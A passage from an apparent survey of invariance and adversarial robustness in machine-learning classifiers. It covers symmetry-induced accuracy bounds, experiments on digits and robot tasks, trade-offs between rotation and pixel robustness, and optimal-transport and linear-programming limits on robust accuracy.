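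Finding security flaws is a less clear case, because a flaw is a property of what the code does, but the names in a project may still indicate where flaws are common. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), renaming identifiers in the test code slightly improved the ranking of vulnerable functions when the detectors were trained on one project, FFmpeg, and tested on another, QEMU. On a random split, where training and test code were more alike, renaming lowered one detector's ranking score from 0.638 to 0.550. Names seem to help detectors within a project but mislead them outside it, so how much performance a detector loses by ignoring names depends on where it will be used.

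Part of that drop may instead have occurred because only the test code had new names, which made it unlike the training code. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that removing line breaks from only the test code lowered one model's performance by about 6.9%, although line breaks in C and C++ seldom affect what a program does. A normaliser can therefore reduce accuracy because the classifier has never seen normalised code. Wang and colleagues avoid this by normalising both the training and test files.

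## Image symmetries: accuracy gained when labels agree and lost when they do not

Images suit the study of invariance better than programs do because the list of transformations can be short and exact. With 90-degree rotations and mirror flips, a square image has at most eight versions, and a computer can produce them all. Researchers can therefore calculate the loss that invariance makes unavoidable and compare it with a trained network's performance.

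A symmetry group is a collection of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the combined effect of any two. The orbit of an image, which earlier sections call an equivalence group, is the set of all images that the group's transformations can produce from it. Under half-turns, the orbit of a printed 0 contains two images that both show a 0, but the orbit of a 6 contains a 6 and a 9.

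### The orbit bound

If a symmetry group includes rotations by any angle, an orbit has infinitely many members, and the sums in the formula for the best invariant accuracy become integrals. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* assumes that each image z has one certain label, y*(z), and a probability density p(z). The "total dissent" of an orbit O is the probability that falls outside its most likely label:

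k(O) = min over labels l of ∫_O p(z) · [y*(z) ≠ l] dz,

where the square bracket is 1 or 0, as in the formula for the best robust accuracy. Adding up the dissent of all orbits gives the bound:

error of any invariant classifier ≥ ∫_F k(O_x) dx,

where F contains one representative x of each orbit O_x. As in the discrete case, an unlimited classifier can reach this bound. The Bayes error is zero when labels are certain, so the whole integral is the cost of invariance.

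Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and that the classifier must ignore horizontal position. Each orbit is a horizontal line. If a fraction c of the lines have a single label, and the most common label covers a fraction m of each remaining line, the lowest possible error is (1 − c)(1 − m). With c = 0.6 and m = 0.7, this error is 0.12.

This bound generalises a simpler one from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*:

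accuracy ≤ Σ_q q · c_q,

where c_q is the fraction of images whose orbits have a majority label with share q. The simpler bound requires a finite symmetry group and orbits whose members are all equally likely. The second condition matters. If an orbit contains a 6 and a 9 and the 6 is nine times as common, calling both of them 6 loses a tenth of the orbit's probability, whereas counting members would suggest a loss of half.

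The 2022 paper tests its bound on pairs of pictures of three coloured ducks. All the ducks turn by the same multiple of 45° between the two pictures, and a network must identify which of the eight multiples it was. In one version, the experimenters reversed the direction of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating both pictures can swap left and right, so a rotation-invariant network cannot detect when the answer is reversed. Reversal makes no difference to turns of 0° and 180°, which are a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, half the orbit has one answer and half has the opposite. The bound on accuracy is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, which the trained network matched.

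### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

Not every transformed image has a label to conflict with, because some never occur in the data. *A General Theory* therefore sorts each pair of an occurring image x and a transformation g into one of three types:

- The symmetry is correct if the transformed image also occurs and has the same label.
- It is incorrect if the transformed image occurs and has a different label.
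- It is extrinsic if the transformed image never occurs.

A single task can contain all three types of symmetry. In digit classification, a half-turn is a correct symmetry for a 0, which stays a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, which is no longer a digit. Only incorrect symmetry adds to the orbit bound. All this assumes that each image's label is certain. When labels are probabilistic, the definitions compare the most likely labels, as before.

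### Digits that turn into other digits

The 2023 paper compares an ordinary convolutional network with one designed to be invariant to all eight combinations of quarter-turns and flips. The table gives their percentage accuracies on printed digits and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Digits and network | All | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96.62 | 97.06 | 92.90 | 98.04 | 97.85 | 94.93 | 96.13 |
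| Printed, invariant | 92.50 | 96.94 | 93.52 | 97.91 | 98.42 | 63.08 | 76.17 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.21 | 98.62 | 98.47 | 98.08 | 97.04 | 97.99 | 96.81 |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.15 | 91.84 | 95.04 | 95.49 | 95.67 | 93.71 | 95.34 |

For the printed digits, the computed limit on an invariant network's accuracy is 90%, because sixes and nines make up a fifth of the images and, if each 6 is an upside-down 9, the network must get half of them wrong. Almost all of the invariant network's lost accuracy was on these two digits. Averaged over the other eight, its accuracy was 97.1%, slightly above the ordinary network's 96.7%.

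Yet the invariant network scored 92.5%, above the calculated upper limit. The paper attributes this to some fonts in which a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. The two digits then belong to different orbits, and an invariant network can label both correctly. The theorem still holds, but the calculation merged separate orbits. Accuracy on 6s and 9s averaged about 70%, so if the network is exactly invariant, roughly two fifths of these digits must be free of conflict. The paper did not test its explanation by comparing the fonts. Alternatively, the network may not have been exactly invariant, since layers that skip pixels can break a symmetry that the design is meant to guarantee.

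Handwriting produces different conflicts. People write 6 and 9 differently enough that the invariant network told most of them apart even though it could not use their orientation. It lost the most accuracy on 2s, which can look like 5s after a vertical flip. A quarter-turn followed by a flip can also make a 4 look like a 7. The paper does not compute a limit for handwriting, which would require knowing how often one person's flipped 2 matches another person's 5. Part of the two-point loss could therefore come from how the network learned rather than from conflicting labels.

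These results are a reason to choose a smaller symmetry group. A network for printed digits could be invariant to small shifts but not to half-turns, and a network for handwriting could leave out invariance to flips.

### A robot that cannot tell left from right

The same paper tests the bound on simulated robots that learn to imitate demonstrations. In a stacking task, the robot places a green triangle on a blue cube, and mirroring the scene mirrors the correct movement. In a sorting task, it must push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Mirroring the scene does not swap these destinations, so a controller with built-in mirror symmetry cannot push in the correct direction in both the original and mirrored scenes.

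If stacking makes up a fraction c of the tasks, the controller can succeed at all of those and at half of the rest, giving a limit of

c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.5c.

Measured success closely followed this line as c varied, while an ordinary network's success remained roughly stable.

The experimenters then removed the conflict by colouring the workspace. They divided the shades of grey into ten bands and drew the left side's shade from the odd-numbered bands and the right side's from the even-numbered ones. A mirrored scene now has its shades on the wrong sides and never occurs in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic and the limit rises to 100%. But the symmetric controller succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for the ordinary network. It could tell left from right only by learning the alternating pattern of shades, whereas an ordinary network can use position directly.

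A smaller example in the paper shows why this can happen with a limited model. Four points in space have labels that depend only on whether a point lies above or below a horizontal plane, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. If the classifier must ignore the difference between above and below, it can use only the points' positions on the plane. These positions form a square whose diagonally opposite corners share a label, so a straight line can classify at most three of the points correctly. Merging inputs therefore makes a linear problem nonlinear, the reverse of its effect in the earlier example of interchangeable interface functions. An unlimited classifier would be perfect in both cases.

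Extrinsic symmetry can also help. In most versions of the duck task, the experimenters changed the pictures in ways that made rotated images unlike anything in the data, for instance by tilting the camera. Rotating a tilted picture is related to turning the ducks, but it does not show how they would look if they had turned. The rotation-invariant network was more accurate than an ordinary one in all of these versions, especially with few training examples. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training set made it nearly as accurate. The result seems to differ from the robot task's because image rotation discards little that the duck task needs, whereas mirroring discards the robot's easiest clue. No general theory yet predicts whether an extrinsic symmetry will help or hurt, so these cases require an experiment as well as the orbit bound.

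### When robust training costs no natural accuracy

Yang and colleagues prove that natural and robust performance do not conflict under two conditions. The transformation sets must divide the images into separate groups, and the probability of each label l, η_l(x), must be the same for every image x in a set. If the model can represent all invariant functions, any function that minimises the worst-case loss then also minimises the ordinary loss.

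The reasoning is short:

1. Since the label distribution is the same throughout each set, the best prediction for one member is also the best for the others. Some function with the lowest ordinary loss is therefore invariant.
2. The worst-case loss of an invariant function equals its ordinary loss, and no function has a worst-case loss below its ordinary loss. The two lowest values are therefore equal.
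3. A function with the lowest worst-case loss has an ordinary loss no higher than that value, so it minimises both.

If every version of each image occurs and the loss function distinguishes between different predictions, the converse also holds, and every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant.

The condition on labels is stricter than it needs to be to preserve accuracy. In the earlier worked example, inputs a and c have label 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Requiring a classifier to give both inputs the same output does not reduce accuracy, because label 1 is the best prediction for both. But it raises a loss that scores probabilities, since no single probability is right for both inputs.

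The condition on sets also depends on which images occur in the data. Yang and colleagues study rotations of up to 30°, and six 30° rotations in a row turn a 6 upside down, so invariance to small rotations at every possible image would force a 6 and a 9 to share a label. The theorem avoids this by considering only images that occur. If digits in the data never lie on their sides, no chain of small rotations within the data connects the upright digits to the upside-down ones.

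Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). An attacker searched 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels. Robust accuracy is accuracy against this attacker, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | SVHN natural | SVHN robust | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with flips and shifts | 95.48 | 18.85 | 92.11 | 9.52 |
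| Random rotations added | 93.97 | 82.60 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Random rotations and invariance penalty | 96.34 | 90.51 | 87.80 | 71.60 |
| Adversarial training | 96.03 | 90.35 | 91.76 | 71.17 |
| Adversarial training and invariance penalty | 96.53 | 92.55 | 90.53 | 77.06 |
| Built-in quarter-turns and flips | 96.07 | 25.12 | 93.39 | 16.85 |
| Built-in symmetry and random rotations | 95.05 | 84.90 | 93.08 | 71.64 |

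On images of house numbers, adversarial training with a penalty for inconsistent scores raised both natural accuracy and robustness. House numbers appear at various angles in unaltered photographs, so a network that handles small rotations better also classifies these photographs better. Adding random rotations alone lowered natural accuracy by 1.5 points, but adding the penalty as well turned this loss into a gain. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the training algorithm caused the initial loss.

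On CIFAR-10, the methods that improved robustness against small rotations lowered the natural accuracy of the same type of network by 0.4 to 4.3 points. A cat turned by 30° is still a cat, so conflicting labels are an unlikely cause. Information lost at the edges of rotated images also seems an unlikely cause, because results were similar when the experimenters added a border so that nothing fell outside the frame. The network may use some of its capacity on rotated versions that rarely occur, since most photographs are upright.

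The built-in symmetry gave little protection on its own because it covers rotations by 90° but not by 30°. That network also had more layers than the others (44 against 32), so its higher natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not come from symmetry. The comparison slightly favours the penalty methods, because Yang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using robust accuracy on the test images. This is a minor concern, since they report that the methods worked well over a wide range of strengths.

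The penalty also required little computation. Training with it on random rotations matched adversarial training's robust accuracy on both datasets without searching for the worst rotation.

### Why invariance reduces the data needed

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, estimate how much data a network saves when it does not have to learn a symmetry from examples. They bound the gap between a classifier's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. For K labels and m examples, the main term is

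√(2 ln 2 · K · N / m),

where N is the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. The radius of the balls depends on how confidently the classifier separates its training examples.

Suppose each of T transformations makes a copy of the basic images that is far from all the other copies. Covering every copy then takes at least T times as many balls as covering one. For an invariant classifier, covering one copy is enough, so the main term of its bound is smaller by a factor of at least √T. Equivalently, it needs at most 1/T as many examples to bring that term down to a given size. For simple shapes on a 16 × 16 grid with all 256 circular shifts, in which whatever leaves one side re-enters on the other, the bound shrinks by a factor of 16. Quarter-turns leave a cross and a circle unchanged, so the copies coincide and the bound does not shrink.

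Sokolić and colleagues compared an invariant network with an ordinary one on MNIST digits rotated in steps of 180°, 90° or 45°. The invariant network was always more accurate, with the largest advantage on small training sets. The ratio of the ordinary network's generalization gap to the invariant network's roughly followed the predicted √T, where T is the number of rotations. With many training examples, the ordinary network did better than predicted, probably because it had learned part of the symmetry from the data.

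Training a CIFAR-10 network with an added penalty for inconsistency under shifts and flips raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images and from 93.7% to 94.5% with 50,000. With 2,500 images, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so the benefit does not always grow as data become scarcer.

Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that the invariant learner does better, since the ordinary learner may lie far below its own bound. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, close this gap for regression, where the task is to predict a number and squared error measures the mistake. Any predictor f splits into its average over each orbit, f̄, and a remainder f⊥ that averages to zero over the orbit. If the true function is invariant and all versions of an input are equally likely, then

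error of f − error of f̄ = average of f⊥(x)².

The remainder can only do harm, because the true function has nothing for it to match. Averaging the predictor over the orbit removes it.

For linear regression with d normally distributed inputs and n > d + 1 examples, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the expected improvement exactly:

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the recorded values, and dim A is the number of independent directions that averaging removes. Take d = 100, n = 201 and σ² = 1. Ordinary least squares then has an expected error of 1.00 above the noise. If the true function is unchanged by any reordering of the inputs, dim A is 99 and invariance lowers this to 0.01. If it is unchanged only when one input changes sign, dim A is 1 and the error falls only to 0.99. The theorem covers squared error and not classification accuracy, but it makes the source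 of the benefit clear. Invariance prevents the model from fitting noise, and the gain vanishes as n grows.

The same decomposition also shows when a false symmetry pays. This extension is not in Elesedy and Zaidi's paper. If the true function has a non-invariant part with average square b, averaging removes that part too and adds b to the error. Enforcing the symmetry still helps as long as

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1) > b.

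In the example with reordered inputs, when the violation is b = 0.1, enforcing invariance helps up to about 1,090 examples and is harmful beyond that. Results from a small experiment can therefore support enforcing a symmetry that would be harmful with more data.

### Rotations and shifts against small pixel changes

Making a network invariant to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case. Each of two classes contains a single image, one with a white dot on a grey background and the other with a black dot in the same place. If grey is coded as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. A linear classifier can place its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker has to move either image by a distance of 1 to reach it.

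A linear classifier that ignores circular shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the overall brightness. In an image with d pixels, a single dot barely changes the brightness, so the gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 2/√d, or about 0.07 for a 28 × 28 image. The classifier still labels both images correctly, so natural accuracy remains perfect and only robustness falls. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide shift-invariant network also learns this linear boundary, and the real networks they trained behaved similarly.

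However, shift invariance does not require such a small gap. One shift-invariant rule answers "white" if the brightest pixel differs from grey by more than the darkest one does, and "black" otherwise. An attacker must move an image by √2/2 (about 0.71) to change this rule's answer, whatever the image's size. For a 28 × 28 image, the linear boundary lowers the distance an attacker must cover from 1 to about 0.04, half the gap between the classes. Most of this loss therefore comes from the boundary the network learns.

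Singla and colleagues also varied the degree of invariance in otherwise similar networks for MNIST by changing the padding around the image. As padding rose from none to 28 pixels, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and resistance to pixel attacks fell. On larger datasets, they found that less shift-invariant designs, such as the older AlexNet, kept more of their accuracy under strong attacks. This evidence is weaker because these designs differ in many other ways and often have lower natural accuracy to begin with.

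Shift invariance increased robustness in one synthetic test and reduced it in another. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, an attacker had to move an input by 0.272 on average to fool a shift-invariant network, compared with 0.129 for an ordinary one. When each class consisted of 50 unrelated random patterns, the average was 0.033 for the invariant network and 0.113 for the ordinary one. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the same sine and cosine, whereas the shifts of a random pattern spread in all directions and can come close to the other class.

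In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues found that training on larger random rotations made networks less resistant to pixel attacks, and that adversarial training against larger pixel changes made them less consistent under rotation. The table gives accuracies in per cent for one network on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

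| Training | Unaltered | Randomly rotated | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial, with random rotations | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Random rotations, then gradual adversarial training with rotations | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Combining both kinds of training lowered accuracy under the pixel attack by 12 points and natural accuracy by over 25, compared with adversarial training alone. The method in the last row of the table recovered 12 points of natural accuracy. It trains the network first on rotated images and then on rotations and pixel changes that grow in three stages. The order matters, since a network trained to resist pixel attacks first and rotations afterwards lost all its resistance to pixel attacks. The last two rows use the same photographs and network, so at least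 those 12 points were lost because of the training algorithm.

If an exactly rotation-invariant classifier resisted attacks on upright images, it would also resist them on rotated ones. Kamath and colleagues point out that rotating an image together with its perturbation does not change the perturbation's size, so an attack that fails on the upright image also fails on the rotated one. A classifier that is both exactly invariant and resistant to attack is difficult to find.

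### Partial symmetry and misplaced confidence

A network does not have to accept a symmetry entirely or reject it. The strength λ of an invariance penalty sets how much inconsistency it may keep, and a short calculation, which follows from the definition of the penalty and is not a published result, shows how this can avoid the orbit bound. Suppose that an orbit contains two images with opposite labels, coded 1 and −1, and that their probabilities μ₁ > μ₂ add up to 1. With squared error as the loss, training chooses scores f₁ and f₂ that minimise

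μ₁(f₁ − 1)² + μ₂(f₂ + 1)² + λ(f₁ − f₂)².

The rarer image keeps a negative score, and so its correct label, as long as

λ < μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁ − μ₂).

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.27, and for 0.6 and 0.4 it is 1.2. Below the threshold, the penalty pulls the two scores together without reducing accuracy on these images, at least with unlimited data and unlimited model capacity. But it also brings both scores closer to the boundary, so with few examples, noise can more easily push one across.

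Another option is to choose the transformations separately for each class. The training set could include upside-down 0s and 8s but leave out upside-down 6s and 9s. *A General Theory* describes existing methods that adapt data augmentation to the class or the individual image as ways to keep correct and extrinsic symmetry while avoiding incorrect symmetry. Normalisation cannot vary by class, because the class is not yet known at prediction time. With augmentation, however, the network has to learn the symmetry, which takes data. Large datasets make that easier, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) lists diminishing benefits on very large datasets among the drawbacks of built-in symmetry.

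Berman and colleagues study calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. An invariant network must assign the same confidence to a 6 and an identical-looking upside-down 9. If the two are equally common and the network classifies both as a 6 with 99% confidence, it will be right only half the time. Berman and colleagues extend the orbit bound to calibration errors and find in experiments that calibration worsens when a network's symmetry does not match the data.

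A network could avoid overconfidence by assigning 50% to each digit. It would then be perfectly calibrated on these images, but it would treat two legible digits as ambiguous. Berman and colleagues introduce "aleatoric bleed", a measure of how much a model confuses uncertainty in the data with uncertainty from the model itself. Mismatched symmetry also increased this confusion.

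## Small perturbations: computing the best robust accuracy from overlapping neighbourhoods

Rotations and flips divide images into separate orbits, but small perturbations connect all images, since we can change an image of a 3 into an image of a 7 in steps as small as we like. As on the real line, a classifier that is invariant to such steps everywhere must be constant, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, is 10%.

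Robust accuracy requires a classifier to give a correct, constant answer only within distance ε of the inputs that occur. For a distribution over finitely many inputs, such as a dataset, the best robust accuracy depends only on which ε-neighbourhoods of these inputs overlap.

### The conflict graph

Each data point v = (x, y) is a node weighted by the point's probability, p_v. Two points conflict if their labels differ and their neighbourhoods T(x) share at least one input. The points that a classifier gets robustly right never include a conflicting pair, because the classifier would have to give the shared input two labels.

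Conversely, some classifier is robustly right about every point in any conflict-free set S. It gives each input in the neighbourhood of a point in S that point's label. Two points in S never demand different labels for the same input, since they would then conflict. Hence

best robust accuracy = max over conflict-free sets S of Σ_{v∈S} p_v.

An input x with probabilistic labels gets one node for each label l, with probability μ(x) · η_l(x). These nodes conflict with one another at every ε. At ε = 0 there are no other conflicts, so the formula gives 1 minus the Bayes error.

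With Euclidean distance, two neighbourhoods overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint then lies in both. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) calls this the midpoint property. It can fail when inputs are discrete. For example, if the inputs are whole numbers and ε = 0.5, then 0 and 1 are 2ε apart but their neighbourhoods don't overlap. Dohmatob also proves a limit for arbitrary attacks that counts only pairs in which one point can become the other. That limit is valid but can overstate the best robust accuracy, because it misses pairs in which neither point can become the other but both can become a third input.

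Suppose that four data points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line have labels 1, 0, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. At ε = 0.6, each point conflicts only with the points next to it. The conflict-free set with the highest total probability contains the two outer points, so the best robust accuracy is 0.8, while a constant classifier reaches 0.5. A classifier can achieve 0.8 and still label all four unaltered points correctly, because the outer neighbourhoods end at 0.6 and 2.4 and so don't restrict its labels at 1 and 2.

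The best invariant accuracy for reversible transformations is a special case, in which T(x) is the same for every member of an equivalence group. Any two members with different labels therefore conflict, so a conflict-free set can contain only one label per group. The best choice is the label with the largest total probability, as in the formula for groups. The graph also covers the one-way pattern z₁ ← x → z₂. The two outer inputs share no destination, so they do not conflict, and keeping both gives the robust accuracy of 0.98 found earlier.

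### Two labels: pairing points and moving probability

Pairing conflicting points shows that some error is unavoidable. Whenever either point in a pair comes up, the attacker replaces it with an input that lies in both neighbourhoods. If the two points are equally probable, every classifier is wrong at least half the time on that pair. In the example, the attacker pairs the point at 1 with a quarter of the probability at 0, and the point at 2 with a quarter of the probability at 3. Each pair adds at least 0.1 to the error rate, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 0.8.

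With two labels, the best pairing always gives the same limit as the best conflict-free set. For finite datasets this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matching two groups of objects. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend it to continuous distributions. Optimal transport asks for the cheapest way to move one probability distribution onto another. Here, moving probability from x to x′ costs 0 if their neighbourhoods overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest total cost of moving one class onto the other and the classes are equally common, then

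best robust accuracy = (1 + C) / 2.

If no neighbourhoods overlap, C is 1 and perfect robust accuracy is possible. If all the probability can move between points whose neighbourhoods overlap, C is 0 and no classifier does better than guessing. In the example, 0.2 out of each class's 0.5 probability can move this way, so C is 0.6 and the formula again gives 0.8.

Dohmatob derives another form of C from Strassen's marriage theorem. For any set U of label-1 points, consider the share of label-1 points that U contains minus the share of label-0 points that conflict with U. C is the largest value of this difference over all choices of U. This form expresses the problem in terms of what a classifier can get right, since a classifier that is right about all of U cannot be right about any point that conflicts with it.

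### Two Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem exactly for two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with means m and −m and the same covariance. The best attack shifts every input of the first class by −z and every input of the second by +z, which moves the two means towards each other. The attacker chooses the permitted z that minimises the length of m − z, measured in standard deviations. If α is this minimum length, the best robust accuracy is Φ(α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a linear classifier achieves it.

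If the classes have spherical distributions with unit variance and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, then α = ‖m‖ − ε for ε ≤ ‖m‖. The same linear classifier is optimal for every such ε, so robustness doesn't reduce natural accuracy.

The result is different if the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. Any feature whose mean is at most ε then becomes useless. Suppose that there are 101 independent features with unit variance, one with mean 1 and a hundred with mean 0.2, and that ε = 0.2. Applying the formula gives these accuracies in per cent:

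| Linear classifier | Unaltered inputs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered inputs, uses all features | 98.7 | 64.0 |
| Best under attack, uses the first feature only | 84.1 | 78.8 |

The hundred weak features together carry more information than the strong one, but the attacker can erase all of them at once. No classifier has robust accuracy above 78.8% here.

### More than two labels

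With three or more labels, a classifier may gain by choosing its answer at random. The attacker knows the probability of each answer for every input but not which answer will come up. Let q_v be the lowest probability, over all inputs in the neighbourhood of v, that the classifier gives the correct label of v. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, show that the best robust accuracy of such classifiers is the solution of a linear programme:

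maximise Σ_v p_v · q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every v, and Σ_{v∈e} q_v ≤ 1 for every set e of points that have different labels and neighbourhoods with an input in common.

The constraint is necessary because the probabilities of the different labels at the common input cannot add up to more than 1. It is also sufficient because, given values of q that satisfy it, the classifier can find the points whose neighbourhoods contain its input and give each label the largest q_v among those points with that label. The constraint ensures that these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the classifier can give any remainder to any label.

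Consider three equally likely points with three different labels, each in conflict with the other two. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right about only one of them, for an accuracy of 1/3. What a randomised classifier can do depends on whether all three neighbourhoods share an input:

- If only pairs overlap, each pair of q values must add up to at most 1. The classifier can set all three to 1/2 by flipping a coin between the two possible labels wherever two neighbourhoods overlap, and its accuracy is 1/2.
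- If all three share an input, the three values together must add up to at most 1, and the accuracy is 1/3 again.

The attacker can enforce the limit of 1/2 in the first case by moving each point to one of its two overlaps at random. Each input the classifier receives is then equally likely to have come from either of two points.

For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the neighbourhoods overlap in pairs from ε = 0.5 and all three meet from ε = 0.577, so randomising helps only between these values. Dai and colleagues found a similar effect with 1,000 points drawn from each of three round clouds whose centres formed a larger triangle. They compared the linear programme's solution with the better of two deterministic rules, dividing the plane into three sectors or giving the same answer everywhere. The better deterministic rule was optimal up to ε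 = 2.5 for tight clouds and 2.3 for wider ones, but did worse than the linear programme's solution beyond that.

When the three points have unequal probabilities, the best accuracy depends on how their neighbourhoods overlap. If all three share a common point, the best accuracy is the largest of the three probabilities. If they overlap only in pairs, it is the larger of that probability and 1/2. Dai and colleagues present these expressions as the optimal loss, but they are accuracies.

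Randomising never helps with two labels. It does not help with equivalence groups either, because all the points in a group share every input. In the general case with three or more labels, the deterministic problem is also much harder to solve than the randomised one. It requires finding the heaviest conflict-free set in an arbitrary graph, which is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The randomised problem is a linear programme, which is tractable if it does not have too many constraints.

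### Computed limits for image collections

Dai and colleagues solved the programme for the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST. The table gives the lowest possible robust error as a percentage. Distances are Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so turning four black pixels white is a perturbation of size 2.

| ε | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
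|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 10.98 | 8.77 | 7.73 |
| 3.5 | 25.87 | 22.83 | 21.81 |
| 4 | not computed | 40.83 | 39.87 |

The steep rise reflects the distances between images. On average, a handwritten 1 is 4.33 away from the nearest image of another digit, so conflicts become common once ε exceeds half that distance. Photographs in CIFAR-10 are further apart. The average distance to the nearest photograph of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class, so on average a photograph's first conflict arises only when ε is above 4, which is enough to change every colour value by 18 steps out of 255. Some photographs have conflicts at much smaller ε.

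Trained networks fall far short of these limits. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three collections: the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs within 2ε, and found the best matching. They then trained networks adversarially and attacked them on the same images. At small ε the networks had some robustness, but less than the limit allows. Training no longer converged beyond ε = 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the two CIFAR-10 classes are the best separated of the three pairs, and it takes a much larger perturbation to reduce every classifier to guessing on them than on the other two pairs.

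The result is similar when the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. On MNIST, the lowest possible error was zero or almost zero until ε = 0.5, at which point the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey and no classifier can beat guessing. On CIFAR-10, it was zero up to about ε = 0.2. The pixel attacks in Kamath and colleagues' experiments changed each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, so conflicts between these images cannot explain the accuracy that networks lose to attacks of that size.

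The gap is wider with more classes. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 photographs each of planes, birds and ships with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises inconsistent answers. At a perturbation size where the lowest possible error was near zero, the network's error on its own training images was about 60%, while guessing gives 67%. Larger networks helped slightly at ε = 1 and hardly at all at larger ε. In a test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, training without the images that even the optimal classifier gets wrong raised the error over the whole training set from 57% to 64%.

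Dai and colleagues also compared the lowest possible error with the certified error of the best networks on a leaderboard by Li and colleagues. On MNIST, the certified error was 27% at ε = 1.52 and 44% at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, it was 60% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 2. Dai and colleagues give the lowest possible error as 0 in all four cases. For MNIST at ε = 2, that figure must be rounded, because conflicts among the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone force an error of about 0.1% over all ten digits. The comparison also overstates how badly the networks do, since certified error includes every input that the verifier cannot prove robust.

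If no two training images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, a classifier can reach the limit on the training images by storing them and giving each input the label of the nearest stored image. An attacker who moves a training image by ε cannot bring it closer to an image of another class than to its own original. The failure of adversarial training to fit these images must therefore come from the networks or from the way they learn.

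### Faster calculations

For ten classes with 5,000 images each, the linear programme has up to 5,001¹⁰ constraints, or about 10³⁷. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only the constraints on pairs, triples or sets of four images. Dropping constraints can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is still a valid upper limit, though possibly a loose one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, they found three million triples and ten million sets of four with a common input, but adding these constraints did not change the limit. At ε = 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs and nearly three hours with triples, and it did not finish in a day with sets of four.

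To check how loose the limit from pairs was, they also calculated an accuracy that some deterministic classifier is certain to reach. The method draws data points in random order and keeps each one that comes up before all the points it conflicts with. No two of the kept points conflict, and a short formula gives their expected total probability. This guaranteed accuracy was close to the limit from pairs up to about ε = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so neither larger overlaps nor randomised answers can change the best robust accuracy much in that range.

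García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the loss from ignoring large overlaps. Let m_k be the weight that the best attack places on inputs shared by exactly k points. Keeping only sets of up to L points then raises the computed accuracy by at most

Σ_{k>L} (k/L − 1) · m_k.

In the triangle whose three neighbourhoods all meet, the attack places a weight of 1/3 on the common input. With L = 2, the formula allows an increase of (3/2 − 1) · 1/3 = 1/6. This matches the actual increase, since dropping the triple constraint raises the limit from 1/3 to 1/2.

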